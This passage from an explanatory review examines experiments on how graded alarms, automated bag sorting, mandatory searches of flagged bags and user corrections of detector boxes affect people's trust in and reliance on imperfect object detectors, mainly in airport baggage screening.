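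The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% accuracy. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems, but the evidence for this is mainly students' comments and trust ratings. Students using the 70% system said they wanted more information, even if it slowed them down.

Each level had six people, so a larger experiment could easily give different results. Zhou also excluded a student who was less accurate than the system, which would tend to make the remaining students look better compared with it. Even so, the students using the graded alarm at 90% accuracy did worse than the system alone.

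The form of the display may explain the contrast with soft highlighting. A tint lets people compare several candidates by eye, whereas a graded alarm gives them one of four messages to interpret for the whole bag. The tasks and participants also differed greatly, so neither experiment settles whether grading helps in general.

### Letting the system clear bags

Zhou also tested automated sorting, which dimmed and hid every image the system judged safe, so the students had to check only those marked "Danger". At 90% accuracy, this would cut the number of images to check from 100 to 34, but 3 of the 30 forbidden items would be in the hidden images. At 70% accuracy, 9 of the 30 would be hidden.

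This design removes one opportunity for over-reliance, because operators never see the bags the system clears and so can't be too quick to agree with it. But it also means that the checkpoint misses everything the system misses, since operators can correct only false alarms.

Zhou compared sorting with the other designs only on trust, so the study doesn't show how well the students performed with it. Students using the 70% system found sorting unacceptable. Students using the 90% system gave sorting the highest trust ratings, although only the reliability ratings differed significantly between designs. High trust is a poor reason to adopt sorting, because operators would never see the mistakes that should make them trust it less.

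### Searching every marked bag

Another way to change who decides is to stop operators from dismissing alarms. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger recommended a hand search of every bag the scanner marks, after professional screeners in their experiment ignored about half of the correct frames. Their results allow a rough estimate of the benefit, assuming a search always finds the bomb and screeners examine unmarked images as carefully as before.

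| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs the scanner marked | 75% | 75% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found, screeners free to dismiss frames | About 54% | About 39% |
| All bombs found, every marked item searched | About 85% | About 80% |

The last row is the marked 75% plus the part of the other 25% that screeners would find. For trays, this is 75% + (0.25 × 40%) = 85%.

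The rule could also make miscues less harmful, because staff who open the bag may find a knife outside the frame. But it doesn't help with bags that have no frame, and screeners might check these less carefully if they came to see the scanner as the main safeguard.

The drawback is extra searches. If a scanner wrongly marked 7% of harmless bags, staff would have to search about 7,000 harmless bags for every 100,000 screened. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a search takes and how dangerous the target is, so a rule that makes sense for bombs might not make sense for scissors.

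### Letting users correct the boxes

Some systems let users delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. This can stop the detector's mistakes from being passed on, and developers can use the corrections to improve the detector. Correcting errors might also change how much people rely on the system, because they are likely to remember the errors they had to fix.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested this with 107 online workers and a simulated face detector. Everyone reviewed 90 images. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told some people that the system was learning from their feedback, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

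In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their detailed results for this experiment are weaker. Trust did not differ significantly between people who corrected boxes and people who only judged them. The researchers also reported no significant difference in estimates of the system's accuracy, although the result was borderline (p = 0.050). People who corrected boxes had a significantly more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Two of the four groups came from an earlier experiment by the same team, so those groups' results do not independently confirm that experiment's finding that corrections reduce trust.

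People's estimates of the detector's accuracy fell from the first round to the last, whether or not they corrected boxes. Repeatedly seeing obvious mistakes may have been enough to make the detector seem worse than it was.

A small loss of trust could be useful if it made people search more carefully for objects the detector missed, or harmful if it made them reject correct boxes. The experiment cannot show which is more likely because it did not measure reliance. Participants had to judge every image, and the researchers excluded those who were often wrong. A better test would have people correct boxes for a while and then search new images, and would measure how many of the detector's missed objects they found and how many of its correct boxes they rejected.
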